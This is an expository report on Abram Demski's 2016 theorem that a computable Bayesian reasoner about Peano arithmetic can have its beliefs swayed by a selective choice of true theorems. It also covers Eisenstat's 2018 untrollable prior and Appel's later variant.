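# "All Mathematicians are Trollable": How the Choice of Proofs Can Sway a Bayesian Reasoner About Mathematics

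## Why put probabilities on theorems, and what was Demski trying to settle?

"All mathematicians are trollable" is the informal name of a 2016 theorem about reasoners who assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It applies to a reasoner that computes those probabilities with a program and updates them by Bayes' rule when it sees a proof. Someone who shows this reasoner only true theorems, but chooses which ones, can push its belief in an unsettled statement as close to 0 or 1 as they like, and can move it back and forth forever.

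Abram Demski proved the theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, an online venue for technical work close to that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. The post was up by May 2016. Demski's follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, carries the date 20 May 2016, and the June newsletter from MIRI lists the original among the forum's new posts. (A listing under Demski's later post *An Untrollable Mathematician* gives 28 January 2018, which is probably the date of an edit.)

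### Doubt about a digit of pi

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. The definition of π determines whether its millionth binary digit is 0 or 1. The correct answer therefore follows logically from things everyone already accepts, so under the standard rules it must have probability 1 and the other answer probability 0. Assigning each answer a probability of one half seems sensible for someone who has not done the calculation, but that person is incoherent under these rules. The rules describe a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of their beliefs and can be uncertain only about things logic leaves open, such as tomorrow's weather.

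Those rules exclude logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Mathematicians express this uncertainty whenever they call a conjecture likely. MIRI's interest in it came from the design of reasoning machines, and the institute's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, devotes a section to it.

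Demski's result is about Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. It consists of rules for adding and multiplying, plus the principle of induction. In this report, "theorem" means a sentence that PA proves. A sentence is refutable if PA proves its negation (Demski's word is "anti-theorem") and undecidable if PA proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Logicians have known since Gödel that undecidable sentences exist. The claim about the digit of π is not one of them, because the calculation can be done in PA, though no one has done it yet.

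A probability assignment is a function that gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is computable if some program can take any sentence and return its number to any desired accuracy. The numbers should also obey some laws. Demski's earlier post *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* uses a version of these laws from Paul Christiano: a tautology gets 1, a contradiction gets 0, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) for all A and B.

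How strict these laws are depends on what counts as a tautology. Propositional coherence covers only the logical relations that follow from "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, "A or not-A" gets probability 1, and "A and B" never gets more than A does. It ignores the structure inside quantified sentences, so a propositionally coherent reasoner may not recognize that "every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" are the same claim. A program can check these laws with truth tables. Coherence with PA is much stricter because it requires probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence, and no program can assign probabilities that way.

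### Why no program can get every theorem right

Part of the obstacle is familiar: a program that searches all possible proofs in order will eventually stop if a sentence is provable or refutable, but will run forever if it is undecidable.

No program can always halt, answer yes to every theorem and answer no to every refutable sentence, even if it is allowed to give any answer on undecidable sentences. This fact is called recursive inseparability.

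Suppose there were such a program, S. We could then write a second program, D, that contains a copy of S and can refer to its own code (a standard construction allows this). D runs S on the sentence "D outputs 1". If S returns yes, D outputs 0; if S returns no, D outputs 1. Since S always halts, D halts too, and PA can verify any finished calculation step by step. So if S returned yes, PA proves that D outputs 0, which refutes the sentence, and S should have returned no. If S returned no, PA proves the sentence, and S should have returned yes. Both answers are wrong, so S cannot exist.

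If a computable assignment gave 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, we could recover S by computing each sentence's value to within a quarter and answering yes if the estimate exceeds one half and no otherwise. Every computable assignment therefore gives some theorem less than 1 or some refutable sentence more than 0, no matter how fast the computer is.

### One rule for observations, another for proofs

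A computable reasoner therefore has to learn mathematics as it goes. It learns from ordinary evidence by Bayes' rule. When it finds out that E is true, it replaces P(A) with P(A and E)/P(E), the share of the E-cases in which A holds. The schemes Demski and Scott Garrabrant were studying treated proofs differently.

Demski's earlier prior (the probabilities a reasoner starts with) comes from building a random theory. The process draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution, keeping each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept, and discarding the rest. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A reasoner can incorporate a new sentence either by conditioning on it with Bayes' rule or by adding it to the axioms before the drawing starts. Demski and Garrabrant noticed that these two methods give different answers.

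A small example shows that conditioning on a sentence can give a different probability from adding it as an axiom. Suppose the possible draws are A, not-A, B and not-B, all equally likely. With no axioms, A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2. Conditioning on "A or B" rules out one of four equally likely cases and raises the probability of A to 2/3. If "A or B" is an axiom instead, A comes out true whenever the first draw is A or not-B (which forces A), and half the time when the first draw is B. The probability of A is then 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8.

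Adding a finite list of axioms can be defined as conditioning on them, but Demski thought this did not address the main problem. No program can carry out all the consistency checks, so in practice a program approximates the prior by running a theorem prover in the background and correcting the random theories as it finds contradictions. The two-update problem is that these corrections are also a way of learning from proofs, but they did not look like a Bayesian update in any of the existing proposals.

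Christiano's "paradox of ignorance", from a 2014 technical report, gives a reason to worry about treating proofs differently from observations. Two reasoners share the same prior and the axioms of PA, and both want to know whether every number has a certain property. Suppose that every number does, but that PA cannot prove it. Both have a machine that checks numbers one at a time and slows down as they grow. The weaker reasoner watches the machine confirm the small cases, and each confirmation is evidence for the general claim. The stronger one proved those cases long ago and already gives them probability 1, so it learns nothing from the machine until it reaches the large numbers. Unless its private proofs raised its belief in the general claim by just as much, its extra computing power has left it worse off. Christiano offered this as a puzzle and suggested several solutions. One is to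 make private proofs count exactly as observations do, which Demski warned is harder than it sounds.

The crudest attempt starts from total ignorance. It gives every sentence, however complex, an independent probability of one half, then conditions on logical relations as proofs reveal them. "A implies (A or B)" is a truth of logic for any B. If "A or B" still has probability one half, independent of A, learning the implication rules out the cases where A is true and "A or B" is false, which halves the odds on A. Proofs of "(A and B) implies A" double the odds instead. There are infinitely many proofs of each kind, so the order of the proof search determines where the belief in A goes. Demski had seen this well before the 2016 theorem and blamed the prior for being too simple. He thought a better prior should move less and less as such proofs accumulate.

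### What a past self would endorse

The strongest motivation for a single Bayesian update came from decision theory. *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, the post to which the trolling theorem responds, begins with a puzzle that Vladimir Slepnev adapted from Wei Dai. A near-perfect predictor called Omega commits to a rule before calculating the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, Omega will ask you for $100. If it is 1, Omega will pay you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 had the digit been 0. The digit turns out to be 0, and Omega asks for the money.

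Before anyone calculates the digit, when each possible value has probability one half, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. A reasoner who has worked out that the digit is 0 sees only a loss of $100 and refuses to pay. Proving a theorem has made the reasoner act in a way that its earlier self would have paid to prevent. Demski's intuition was to accept that ignorance is better here, and to judge whole policies using a prior from before the digit is known.

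Most theorems don't involve Omega, and for those a reasoner of this kind should act like anyone who has learned something. It will if it follows Bayes' rule. When its new beliefs are its old ones conditioned on the existence of a proof, the plan that looked best in advance for that case still looks best once the proof is found. Under any other rule, the past self would foresee the revision and want to change it. Demski requires that the past self have no such wish, and calls this reflective consistency.

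It should also make no difference who found the proof. If the reasoner knows that another computer runs the same logic as its internal theorem prover, it should treat the output of both the same way. Demski calls this property "naturalistic". It removes the paradox of ignorance because internal and external proofs now change the reasoner's beliefs by the same rule.

For this reason the reasoner conditions on □t, the sentence "t is provable in PA", rather than on t itself. □t is also a sentence of arithmetic, since numbers can encode proofs. A commenter found it suspicious to condition on provability. Demski replied that the reasoner's past self does not automatically trust whatever its future self proves, so it would endorse reacting to the fact that t was proved but would remove a hard-wired update on t.

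*All Mathematicians are Trollable* concedes a weakness in the argument, which equates seeing a particular proof with learning the abstract fact that some proof exists. By 18 June 2016, Demski was calling the resulting model of bounded rationality "highly questionable" in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*.

### The prior, and the question it left open

The reflective argument needed a prior, so *Naturalistic Logical Updates* reuses the random theory but changes the consistency test. The old test checked whether a sentence contradicted the earlier ones in full logic, which no program can always determine. The new test looks only at "and", "or", "not", "if" and □, and treats everything else as a unit without analyzing its internal structure. It then checks whether the sentences contradict one another under a logic named GLS.

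GL, a weaker relative of GLS, contains the general principles about provability that PA can prove. GLS contains all the true ones, including □x → x (if x is provable, x is true). By a theorem of Martin Löb, PA proves □x → x only when it already proves x. Under GL, a random theory could therefore contain both □t and not-t, and learning that t is provable would still leave t in doubt. Under GLS, conditioning on □t raises the probability of t to 1. Demski compares using GLS to reasoning about PA with PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. GLS is also decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether one statement follows from others, so the new test always finishes.

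That makes the prior computable. For any sentence A, at least one of A and not-A always passes the test, and each has a positive chance of being drawn every time, so the theory eventually contains one of them. A program can follow the tree of possible draws until the branches that have not settled A have negligible total probability, and then read off P(A). The prior starts with hardly any arithmetic built in, and the reasoner learns arithmetic one theorem at a time, by conditioning on □t when a proof of t arrives.

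Demski's post does not show where all this conditioning leads, or even prove that the beliefs converge. Demski admits that the construction lacks uniform coherence, which roughly requires that beliefs come to respect logical relations across whole families of sentences that a program can easily generate. MIRI announced a paper on this standard in its May 2016 newsletter.

Belief in a theorem or a refutable sentence goes to 1 or 0 once the proof or disproof arrives, and stays there. An undecidable sentence has neither, and each new theorem about something else may shift its probability. If the prior gave positive probability to all theorems taken together, these shifts would have to die out, because the conditional probabilities would approach a definite ratio. But Demski's argument in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* implies that no computable prior of this kind can do so, because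 it would then have a positive chance of randomly generating a complete and consistent theory containing PA, which is impossible. So nothing yet guaranteed that belief in an undecidable sentence would settle as proofs accumulated, or that the value it settled on would not depend on the order of the proofs.

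## How can true theorems alone push a belief up or down?

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that replacing a prior of one half for every sentence with a more sophisticated prior doesn't make a reasoner's beliefs harder to manipulate. Demski had expected that it would.

The simplest version is the post's Theorem 3, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant. The reasoner conditions on theorems themselves, not on the fact that they are provable. Its probabilities are computable and propositionally coherent, and it gives no theorem probability 0, a condition Demski calls "weak non-dogmatism". Without this condition, Bayes' rule would sometimes require dividing by zero.

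### Halving the odds

The troll can start with any sentence x whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. It first looks for a theorem t that the reasoner would give a probability of at most 1/2 if it assumed x (P(t|x) ≤ 1/2).

Some theorem always has probability at most 1/2 given x. If every theorem had probability above 1/2 given x, then every refutable sentence would have probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing P(·|x) and comparing it with 1/2. No program can do this, because the two sets are recursively inseparable.

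(There is a small wrinkle. A program that only approximates probabilities may never finish comparing a value of exactly 1/2 with 1/2. Running the argument with a threshold of 2/3 leaves a gap between theorems and refutable sentences, so the comparison always finishes. It yields a theorem t₁ with P(t₁|x) ≤ 2/3. Assuming t₁ as well as x and repeating the argument yields a second theorem t₂, and "t₁ and t₂" is then a single theorem with probability at most 4/9 given x.)

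The troll keeps t hidden and shows the reasoner x→t. This is also a theorem, because anything implies a theorem. Conditioning on it removes the cases where x is true and t is false. It removes none of the cases where x is false, since "if x then t" holds automatically in those. The odds of x, P(x)/P(not-x), therefore become

P(x and t) / P(not-x) = P(t|x) × (old odds of x).

One true theorem has at least halved the odds of x. The updated reasoner is still computable, coherent and weakly non-dogmatic, so the troll can find another suitable theorem and lower the odds again. To raise the belief instead, the troll lowers the belief in not-x by finding a theorem s with P(s|not-x) ≤ 1/2 and showing not-x→s. This at least doubles the odds of x.

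Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. Someone who finds that hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom. The reasoner similarly becomes less confident in x when it learns that x implies a sentence t that it doubts. But t is true whether or not x is, so the implication is no evidence for or against x. The reasoner can't discount the implication because it doesn't yet know that t is a theorem.

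Every consequence the troll uses is true. One reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation from 2018, thought the troll was showing both "A implies B" and "not B", but that would disprove A.

### A worked example

Suppose x and the theorems t₁, t₂, t₃, … are independent and each starts at probability 1/2. Each theorem x→tᵢ then halves the odds of x, so after k of them P(x) = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ). The table tracks P(x) through ten moves down and twenty moves up, then shows what happens if the troll reveals the hidden theorems.

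| What the reasoner sees, in order | Odds of x | P(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| x→t₁ to x→t₁₀ | 1 : 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| not-x→t₁₁ to not-x→t₃₀ | 1,024 : 1 | about 99.9% |
| t₁ to t₁₀ themselves | 1,048,576 : 1 | about 99.9999% |
| t₁₁ to t₃₀ themselves | 1 : 1 | 50% |

Seeing t₁ to t₁₀ undoes the first ten moves. By that point x implies all ten theorems, but if x is false, each still has only an even chance of being true. Learning that all ten are true therefore multiplies the odds of x by 1,024. The step in the last row undoes the other twenty moves in the same way. The reasoner is then back at one half, where it would have been if the troll had shown it the thirty theorems directly, so the troll's influence depends on withholding them.

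A commenter on Demski's post wondered whether a theorem prover could limit the damage by always following "x implies y" with "not-x implies y", since the two together prove y. In the example, each pair would return the probability of x to exactly one half. In general, each pair has the same effect as showing the reasoner y alone. This removes the troll's extra influence, but it doesn't guarantee that the belief will settle as the reasoner sees more theorems.

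To keep moving a belief up and down, the troll must also avoid pushing it to exactly 0 or 1, because Bayes' rule can't change it after that. Weak non-dogmatism doesn't prevent this for undecidable sentences. A slightly stronger condition, that every propositionally consistent sentence starts with positive probability, does prevent it. If x is undecidable, both x and not-x are consistent with any set of theorems, so both keep positive probability however many theorems the troll shows.

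Computability is the assumption that is hard to give up. If a reasoner gave every theorem probability 1 from the start, a troll could show it nothing new, but no program can compute such probabilities. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that a program can at best make guesses that eventually settle on the right values, with no guarantee at any stage of how close they are. They suggest a weaker requirement, that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" should be certain of B. Every propositionally coherent reasoner already meets this requirement, so it does not protect against a troll.

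### When the reasoner learns only that a proof exists

Demski himself proposed that the reasoner obey GLS and condition on □t, the fact that t is provable. Theorem 1 shows that a troll can manipulate this reasoner too, although the troll directly changes its belief in ◊x, the statement that x is not refutable, rather than in x.

The troll proves x→y, so the reasoner learns □(x→y). If x is refutable (not-◊x), PA proves x→y for every y, so P(□(x→y)|not-◊x) = 1. The update therefore multiplies the odds of ◊x by P(□(x→y)|◊x), and the troll needs a theorem y that makes this factor at most 1/2.

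One lemma in the post is meant to supply a theorem y with P(◊y|◊x) ≤ 1/2, but its proof has an inequality backwards. One case of the proof requires ◊¬c to be no more probable than □¬c, where c is a refutable sentence. But in GLS whatever is provable is not refutable, so □¬c implies ◊¬c, and ◊¬c is at least as probable as □¬c.

A different lemma repairs the proof. (The repair is not in Demski's post.) It says that some theorem y has P(□(x→y)|◊x) ≤ 1/2, which is exactly what the troll needs. Suppose instead that this probability were above 1/2 for every theorem. If c is refutable, then ¬c is a theorem, so □(x→¬c) would have probability above 1/2 given ◊x. Now □(x→c) and □(x→¬c) can't both hold, because together they would make x refutable and contradict ◊x. That leaves □(x→c) with probability below 1/2. The same test would then be above 1/2 for every theorem and below it for every refutable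 sentence, and again no program can separate them. (Starting from 2/3 deals with exact ties here too.)

Theorem 1 follows, along with two corollaries about x itself. In GLS, x implies ◊x, so P(x) is at most P(◊x). If P(◊x) is strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can push it toward 0, which forces P(x) toward 0 as well. By the same argument applied to not-x, the troll can push P(x) toward 1 if P(□x) is strictly between 0 and 1.

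These conditions protect some sentences from trolling, such as Gödel's sentence G. PA proves that G is equivalent to "G is not provable". Once the reasoner sees that proof, G follows in GLS. If G were provable, it would be true and therefore not provable, which is a contradiction. So G is not provable, and therefore it is true. The reasoner's belief in G goes to 1 and stays there, even though PA can't decide G.

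Not every undecidable sentence escapes this way. Suppose that, as proofs came in, every sentence x eventually reached either P(□x) = 0 or P(□¬x) = 0. A program could wait for one of these to happen, answering "refutable" in the first case and "theorem" in the second. It would always halt. It would also never misclassify a theorem or a refutable sentence, because weak non-dogmatism keeps P(□t) above 0 for every theorem t. Since no such program exists, some sentences stay open forever, and the troll can keep moving them. (The program has to recognize when a probability is exactly 0, which isn't possible for every computable assignment. It is possible for Demski's prior, where a probability of 0 means that GLS rules the sentence out given the proofs so far, and GLS is decidable.)

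Theorem 2 uses this to show that a troll can keep the reasoner's beliefs from converging. The troll takes any sequence of updates on provable theorems and inserts extra ones. In each round, it takes a few more of the open sentences and pushes the probability of each down and then up, so that some sentence's probability repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. The reasoner still sees every theorem in the original sequence. If that sequence includes all the theorems of PA, the troll only needs to delay some theorems while it shows others, and never withholds any permanently.

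### Could the reasoner see it coming?

The troll described so far has to search for theorems that the reasoner doubts, which takes computing power. Demski's first post expressed a hope, which Demski already thought unlikely to come true, that some prior could resist every troll with no more computing power than the reasoner. Prediction looked like another possible defense. If the reasoner expects a theorem with near certainty, seeing it changes almost nothing. (Someone at MIRI also suggested modeling how the troll selects its proofs, which Demski did not yet know how to do.)

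Demski's follow-up of 20 May 2016 describes a troll that needs no cleverness at all. It lists the theorems of PA in any order, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and shows the reasoner x→y₁, x→y₂, x→y₃ and so on. Demski presents the argument in terms of provability, but it is simpler when the reasoner updates on the theorems directly. After n steps, the odds of x are the original odds multiplied by

P(y₁ and y₂ and … and yₙ | x).

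Each step multiplies the odds by the probability of the next theorem, given x and the earlier ones. A reasoner that predicts well can bring these factors close to 1, but their product can still go to 0. For example, if the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the product after n steps is 1/(n+1). To keep its belief in x from going to 0, the reasoner needs the factors to approach 1 fast enough that their product stays above some positive number. This means it has to give positive probability to x and all the theorems of PA being true together.

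Demski shows that x and all the theorems together cannot have positive probability. The proof uses the prior to build a program that goes through all the sentences and decides each one at random, using the reasoner's probabilities given the answers so far. If x and all the theorems together had positive probability, the program would have a positive chance of answering yes to every theorem. Its answers would then form a complete and consistent extension of PA.

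No deterministic program can produce a complete, consistent extension of PA, and Jockusch and Soare proved that a randomized program has zero chance of producing one. The second result doesn't follow immediately from the first, because a program that prints coin flips will almost certainly print an infinite sequence that no deterministic program could. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes*, give a modern account of Jockusch and Soare's theorem and prove a stronger one. They show that even the chance of correctly producing the first n answers of some such extension falls to zero as n grows, at a rate that a program can bound.

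For a computable prior, recursive inseparability also gives a shorter argument. Suppose the product levels off at some q > 0. At some point it drops below 4q/3, and the remaining theorems together can then reduce it by less than a quarter. So, given x and the theorems listed up to that point, every theorem has probability above 3/4 and every refutable sentence has probability below 1/4. That would again give a program that separates theorems from refutable sentences, which recursive inseparability rules out.

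So the product goes to 0, and so does belief in x. A second troll that shows not-x→y₁, not-x→y₂ and so on would drive an identical reasoner's belief in x to 1. Both trolls show only theorems, and neither needs to know anything about the reasoner, since the same troll works on every prior of this kind.

The same fact explains a saying Demski once heard, that "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell". Log-loss, a common way to score forecasters, gives a penalty of −log p when something they assigned probability p happens. Since the joint probability of the first n theorems goes to 0 as n grows, the total loss of any computable forecaster who predicts them one at a time grows without bound.

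A reasoner can be trolled even if it has far more computing power than the troll. Demski imagines one with a strong pattern-finder built in, such as a bounded form of Solomonoff induction (a method that predicts a sequence by weighing up the programs that might be producing it). The troll's list of theorems might follow a simple, fast algorithm that this method should detect. But if the reasoner is computable and coherent, its confidence in the next theorem must grow too slowly to stop the troll from moving its belief in x.

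The reasoner can do better by proving theorems before the troll uses them. If it already knows y, learning x→y gives it no new information. But this works only if the troll doesn't influence which theorems the reasoner proves. If the reasoner hurries to prove whatever it expects the troll to use next, the troll is still choosing the order.

### Trolling oneself

Demski's main worry was that a reasoner proving its own theorems might prove them in an order that misleads it, as a troll's choice of proofs would. At the time of the follow-up, Demski did not know whether any order was guaranteed to make beliefs converge. Earlier work on logical uncertainty had needed few assumptions about the theorem prover, but now a reasoner might need rules about which proofs to look for next to avoid misleading itself. Demski also expected uniform coherence to be out of reach if beliefs couldn't be made to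 converge.

Theorem 3 applies to any sentence the reasoner is still unsure about, including one that PA will later prove, so it matters even if beliefs about undecidable sentences don't. If x is a theorem, weak non-dogmatism keeps its probability above 0, but the troll can push it as close to 0 as it likes. The probability jumps to 1 when the proof of x arrives. Until then, the reasoner may act on a probability of 0.1% for something true, or 99.9% for something false.

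Demski found the result "concerning but not yet totally damning" for the approach. The argument for Bayesian updates on proofs had been that a reasoner's past self would want to change any other update rule. Now it seemed that a reasoner could satisfy its past self only by making itself easier to manipulate.

A month later, *Questioning GLS-Coherence* weakened that case. Demski had assumed that a past self endorses its future self's plans only if the future beliefs match the past self's conditional probabilities. But the past self can also endorse those plans if it defers to its future self, meaning that if it learned its future self would give a sentence probability p, it would adopt p too. This deference forces the updates to be Bayesian only if the past self knows exactly how its future self will respond to each proof. A reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics often can't know this,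 because its future self may do calculations that it can't yet carry out. Demski concluded that the Bayesian update on proofs, the part of the design that the trolls exploit, wasn't needed.

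## How did Eisenstat's 2018 prior escape the theorem, and at what cost?

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* reports a remark by someone at MIRI about the result. Suppose a friend shows you balls from a ball pit and every one is blue. If the friend picks balls at random, most of the pit is probably blue, but if the friend is looking for blue ones, you have learned very little about the pit. The trolled reasoner ignores this difference when it learns that "x implies t", because it doesn't consider that someone chose to show it that fact.

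The remark suggested that a reasoner could defend itself by modeling how the troll chooses what to show it. If the reasoner already expected a long run of evidence against x, it would have little reason to change its mind when the run arrived. Sam Eisenstat of MIRI later used part of this idea in a prior that takes into account that someone showed the reasoner a sentence, and when, but assumes a very simple way of choosing what to show. Demski published the prior in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, working largely from Eisenstat's notes.

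### Treating proofs as announcements

The prior reuses Demski's random theory, which draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution μ and throws out any that contradict the ones it has kept. μ gives every sentence positive weight. The test for contradiction now uses only propositional logic. P(φ) is still the probability that φ appears in the resulting infinite list.

As before, exactly one of φ and not-φ eventually appears, which keeps the prior computable. While φ is still open, each new entry has a chance of at least μ(φ) + μ(not-φ) of being φ or not-φ. For example, if the two weights are 1/22 each, the chance that φ is still open after 50 entries is below 1%, so we know in advance how many entries a program has to check.

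Eisenstat read the list as a series of announcements that an outside source, which Demski calls Nature, will make to the reasoner in order. When a proof of φ arrives as the nth announcement, the reasoner conditions on "the nth announcement is φ" rather than on "φ is true", which in this model means only that φ is announced at some point.

After n announcements, the rest of the list is a fresh run of the same process with those n sentences already in place. Conditioning on an announcement therefore has the same effect as adding the sentence to the axioms. These are the two kinds of update that Demski and Garrabrant had found to give different results. In the earlier example with A and B, conditioning on "the first announcement is 'A or B'" gives A a probability of 5/8, the same as adding "A or B" as an axiom.

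### The floor and the ceiling

Suppose the announcements so far don't settle φ, meaning that neither φ nor not-φ follows from them propositionally. Then φ could be the next announcement. The chance of this is at least μ(φ), because throwing out contradictory draws can only make the remaining ones more likely. In the same way, not-φ could come next, with a chance of at least μ(not-φ). So

μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(not-φ).

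The troll can't move these limits, because μ never changes.

The halving example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose x, ten theorems t₁ to t₁₀, and the negations of all eleven each have a weight close to 1/22, leaving very little for implications and everything else. The troll announces x→t₁, x→t₂ and so on, as before.

After k implications, 2k + 2 of the sentences matter to x, and each is equally likely to come up first:

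- If x comes up, x is true.
- If not-x comes up, or the negation of any of the k theorems, x is false.
- If one of the k theorems comes up, its implication no longer matters, and the reasoner is where it would have been with k − 1 implications.

Writing pₖ for the probability of x after k implications, this gives

pₖ = (1 + k·pₖ₋₁) / (2k + 2), with p₀ = 1/2,

and the solution is pₖ = (1 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹) / (k + 1).

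| Implications shown | P(x) if the reasoner conditions on the implications | P(x) if it conditions on the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

The floor, μ(x), is about 4.5%. Under the old rule, x survives only if ten independent even chances all come out right. Under the new one, x has to come up before not-x and before the negation of any of the ten hidden theorems. Its chance of coming up before all eleven is about 1 in 12, and its chance of surviving is slightly better because some of the theorems may come up first and rule out their own negations.

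A troll with an endless supply of theorems gains less and less from them. The weights add up to 1, so it must eventually use theorems whose negations have tiny weights and are therefore unlikely to come up before x does.

### Why this doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem

The 2016 theorem still holds for this prior, because the probabilities are computable and propositionally coherent, and no theorem gets probability 0. If the reasoner conditioned on "x→t is true", a troll could still manipulate its probabilities as much as before.

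Learning that x→t appears on the list at some point multiplies the odds of x by P(t|x), as in the old update. Learning that x→t is the next announcement is much more specific information, so the update is different. In the example, the first implication multiplies the odds of x by 3/5, compared with 1/2 under the old rule, and the tenth multiplies them by about 9/10.

Eisenstat's reasoner resists the troll because it no longer needs to predict theorems. It is no better at predicting them. The argument in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* still applies unchanged, so the reasoner gives probability zero to all the theorems of PA turning up together.

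### Why beliefs settle

A belief that stays between a floor and a ceiling can still swing between them forever. The usual convergence theorems for Bayesian reasoners don't rule this out, because they allow exceptions that have probability zero under the reasoner's own prior. This reasoner is certain that the source will eventually announce x or not-x. If x is undecidable and the source announces only theorems, it will never announce either, so the sequence of announcements the reasoner sees is one of those exceptions.

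Demski therefore argues separately that belief in an unsettled x converges, and a reader's comment on the post supplies the numbers. For any small margin ε, there is a finite set Φ of sentences, including x and not-x, such that the total weight outside Φ is less than μ(x)·ε/2. While x is unsettled, the process is more than 2/ε times as likely to draw x as to draw anything outside Φ, so the chance that it draws an outside sentence before x is settled is less than ε/2. To within that error, P(x) depends only on what happens inside Φ.

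There are only finitely many ways to label the sentences in Φ true or false. A new announcement can affect the sentences in Φ only by permanently ruling out some of these labelings, so at some point the announcements have ruled out every labeling they ever will. From then on, P(x) moves by less than ε. This holds for any ε, so P(x) converges.

The surviving labelings depend on which sentences the source eventually announces but not on their order, and the limit doesn't depend on the order either. The argument also limits how many moves larger than ε the troll can make, because each one rules out at least one labeling. We can compute a cap on the number of such moves from μ in advance, although it grows exponentially with the size of Φ.

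If the source eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limiting beliefs assign probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. They form a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of PA, and they respect the logic of quantifiers even though the consistency test doesn't take quantifiers into account. But no program can compute these limiting beliefs, so although the reasoner's beliefs converge, it has no general way to calculate when a belief has come within ε of its final value.

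### What the prior gives up

The floor protects some sentences much better than others, because only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given ε. One reader of the hand-drawn version that Demski posted in March 2018 concluded that a troll can still move the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences anywhere between ε and 1 − ε.

That is a slight overstatement, because any sentence that implies another also protects it. For example, "x or y" can't fall below μ(x) while x is open, even if "x or y" has little weight itself. But a long sentence that few others bear on has almost no protection. The reader found this especially unnatural in arithmetic, where an induction argument can produce infinitely many sentences that seem essentially the same, and any μ has to give more weight to a few of them.

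Another reader asked whether the beliefs mean anything if a troll can move them anywhere between the two limits. The answer in the comments was that they still come from a distribution over propositionally consistent possibilities, and that they converge. This is reassuring about the long run but less so about any particular moment, since x in the worked example could be a theorem and the reasoner would still give it a probability of 9% until a proof arrived.

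The reasoner also never learns that its source is selective. The bound and the convergence hold even if an adversary picks the order, but the reasoner keeps expecting the next announcement to be a random draw from μ. Someone with the same habit, who believed that a ball pit was half red, could watch a hundred blue balls come out and still give the next one a 50% chance of being red. For this reason, a commenter who defended the prior called its way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty". The reasoner's protection depends on this fixed expectation, which keeps the floor in place.

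According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the prior gave a Bayesian solution to one of the basic problems that had pushed researchers toward non-Bayesian methods. Garrabrant, who scored the institute's research against earlier predictions, gave the prior a 2, for "weak-to-modest progress", and counted it as a 2017 result because Eisenstat had found it that year.

The review also mentions a then-unpublished construction by Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a Bayesian prior that relies on the beliefs of a logical inductor (a non-Bayesian reasoner built from market prices). The inductor has to keep supplying those beliefs, which MIRI conceded was "arguably cheating".

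### Appel's attempt to learn more about the source

Within days of Demski's post, Alex Appel, a MIRI contractor and summer intern that year, tried to make the prior less rigid. Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) starts from an earlier variant of Demski's prior that draws whole programs, each of which prints a list of sentences. That variant can give positive probability to an infinite list such as the axioms of PA, and it lets a reasoner come to trust a program whose output has been right so far. But no one can say in advance how long to wait for one of these programs to print φ, so no one can calculate P(φ) to a known accuracy.

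Appel's alternative uses programs that check lists of sentences instead of printing them. Each checker accepts or rejects a list within a time limit. One checker could test for propositional consistency. Another could implement trust in a program M by rejecting any list that contains both "M outputs φ" and not-φ. Eisenstat's prior is the special case with a single checker.

In the general version, the process keeps adding random checkers to a pool if they accept the list so far. To decide between φ and not-φ, it first removes any checker that runs out of time or rejects both. If the rest disagree, it picks a side with probability proportional to the total weight of that side's checkers, then removes the checkers on the other side. With an even coin flip, the reasoner would keep getting half of these disputes wrong forever. As true theorems come in, checkers that conflict with them drop out,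 leaving those that fit them all. Appel expected the reasoner to end up trusting the right checkers.

Appel listed the main claims under the heading "Handwaving", including the claim that the reasoner would learn every true constraint that a program can check in the time allowed. Testing for full propositional consistency can take exponential time, and it rules out the doubt that real reasoners plainly have about hard logic puzzles, so Appel had proposed a rule that was faster to check. Appel asked readers to look for holes and soon found one in this rule. A list can satisfy the rule for a long time and then reach a point where the rule forbids both φ and not-φ. A reasoner using this prior would become nearly certain that a rule that had always held would one day fail.

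The calculation also relies on φ or not-φ coming up reasonably soon. It doesn't fit a reasoner that expects to see neither for an astronomically long time, as is sensible for a very hard conjecture.

### A limit on modeling a selective speaker

Demski returned to the ball-pit problem in March 2020 with *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*. It considers a listener who has beliefs about the world and about what a speaker will say. The listener is sure that the speaker is honest, but allows for a rich range of ways the speaker might choose what to mention. Demski proved that no program can compute such a listener's beliefs if they are coherent.

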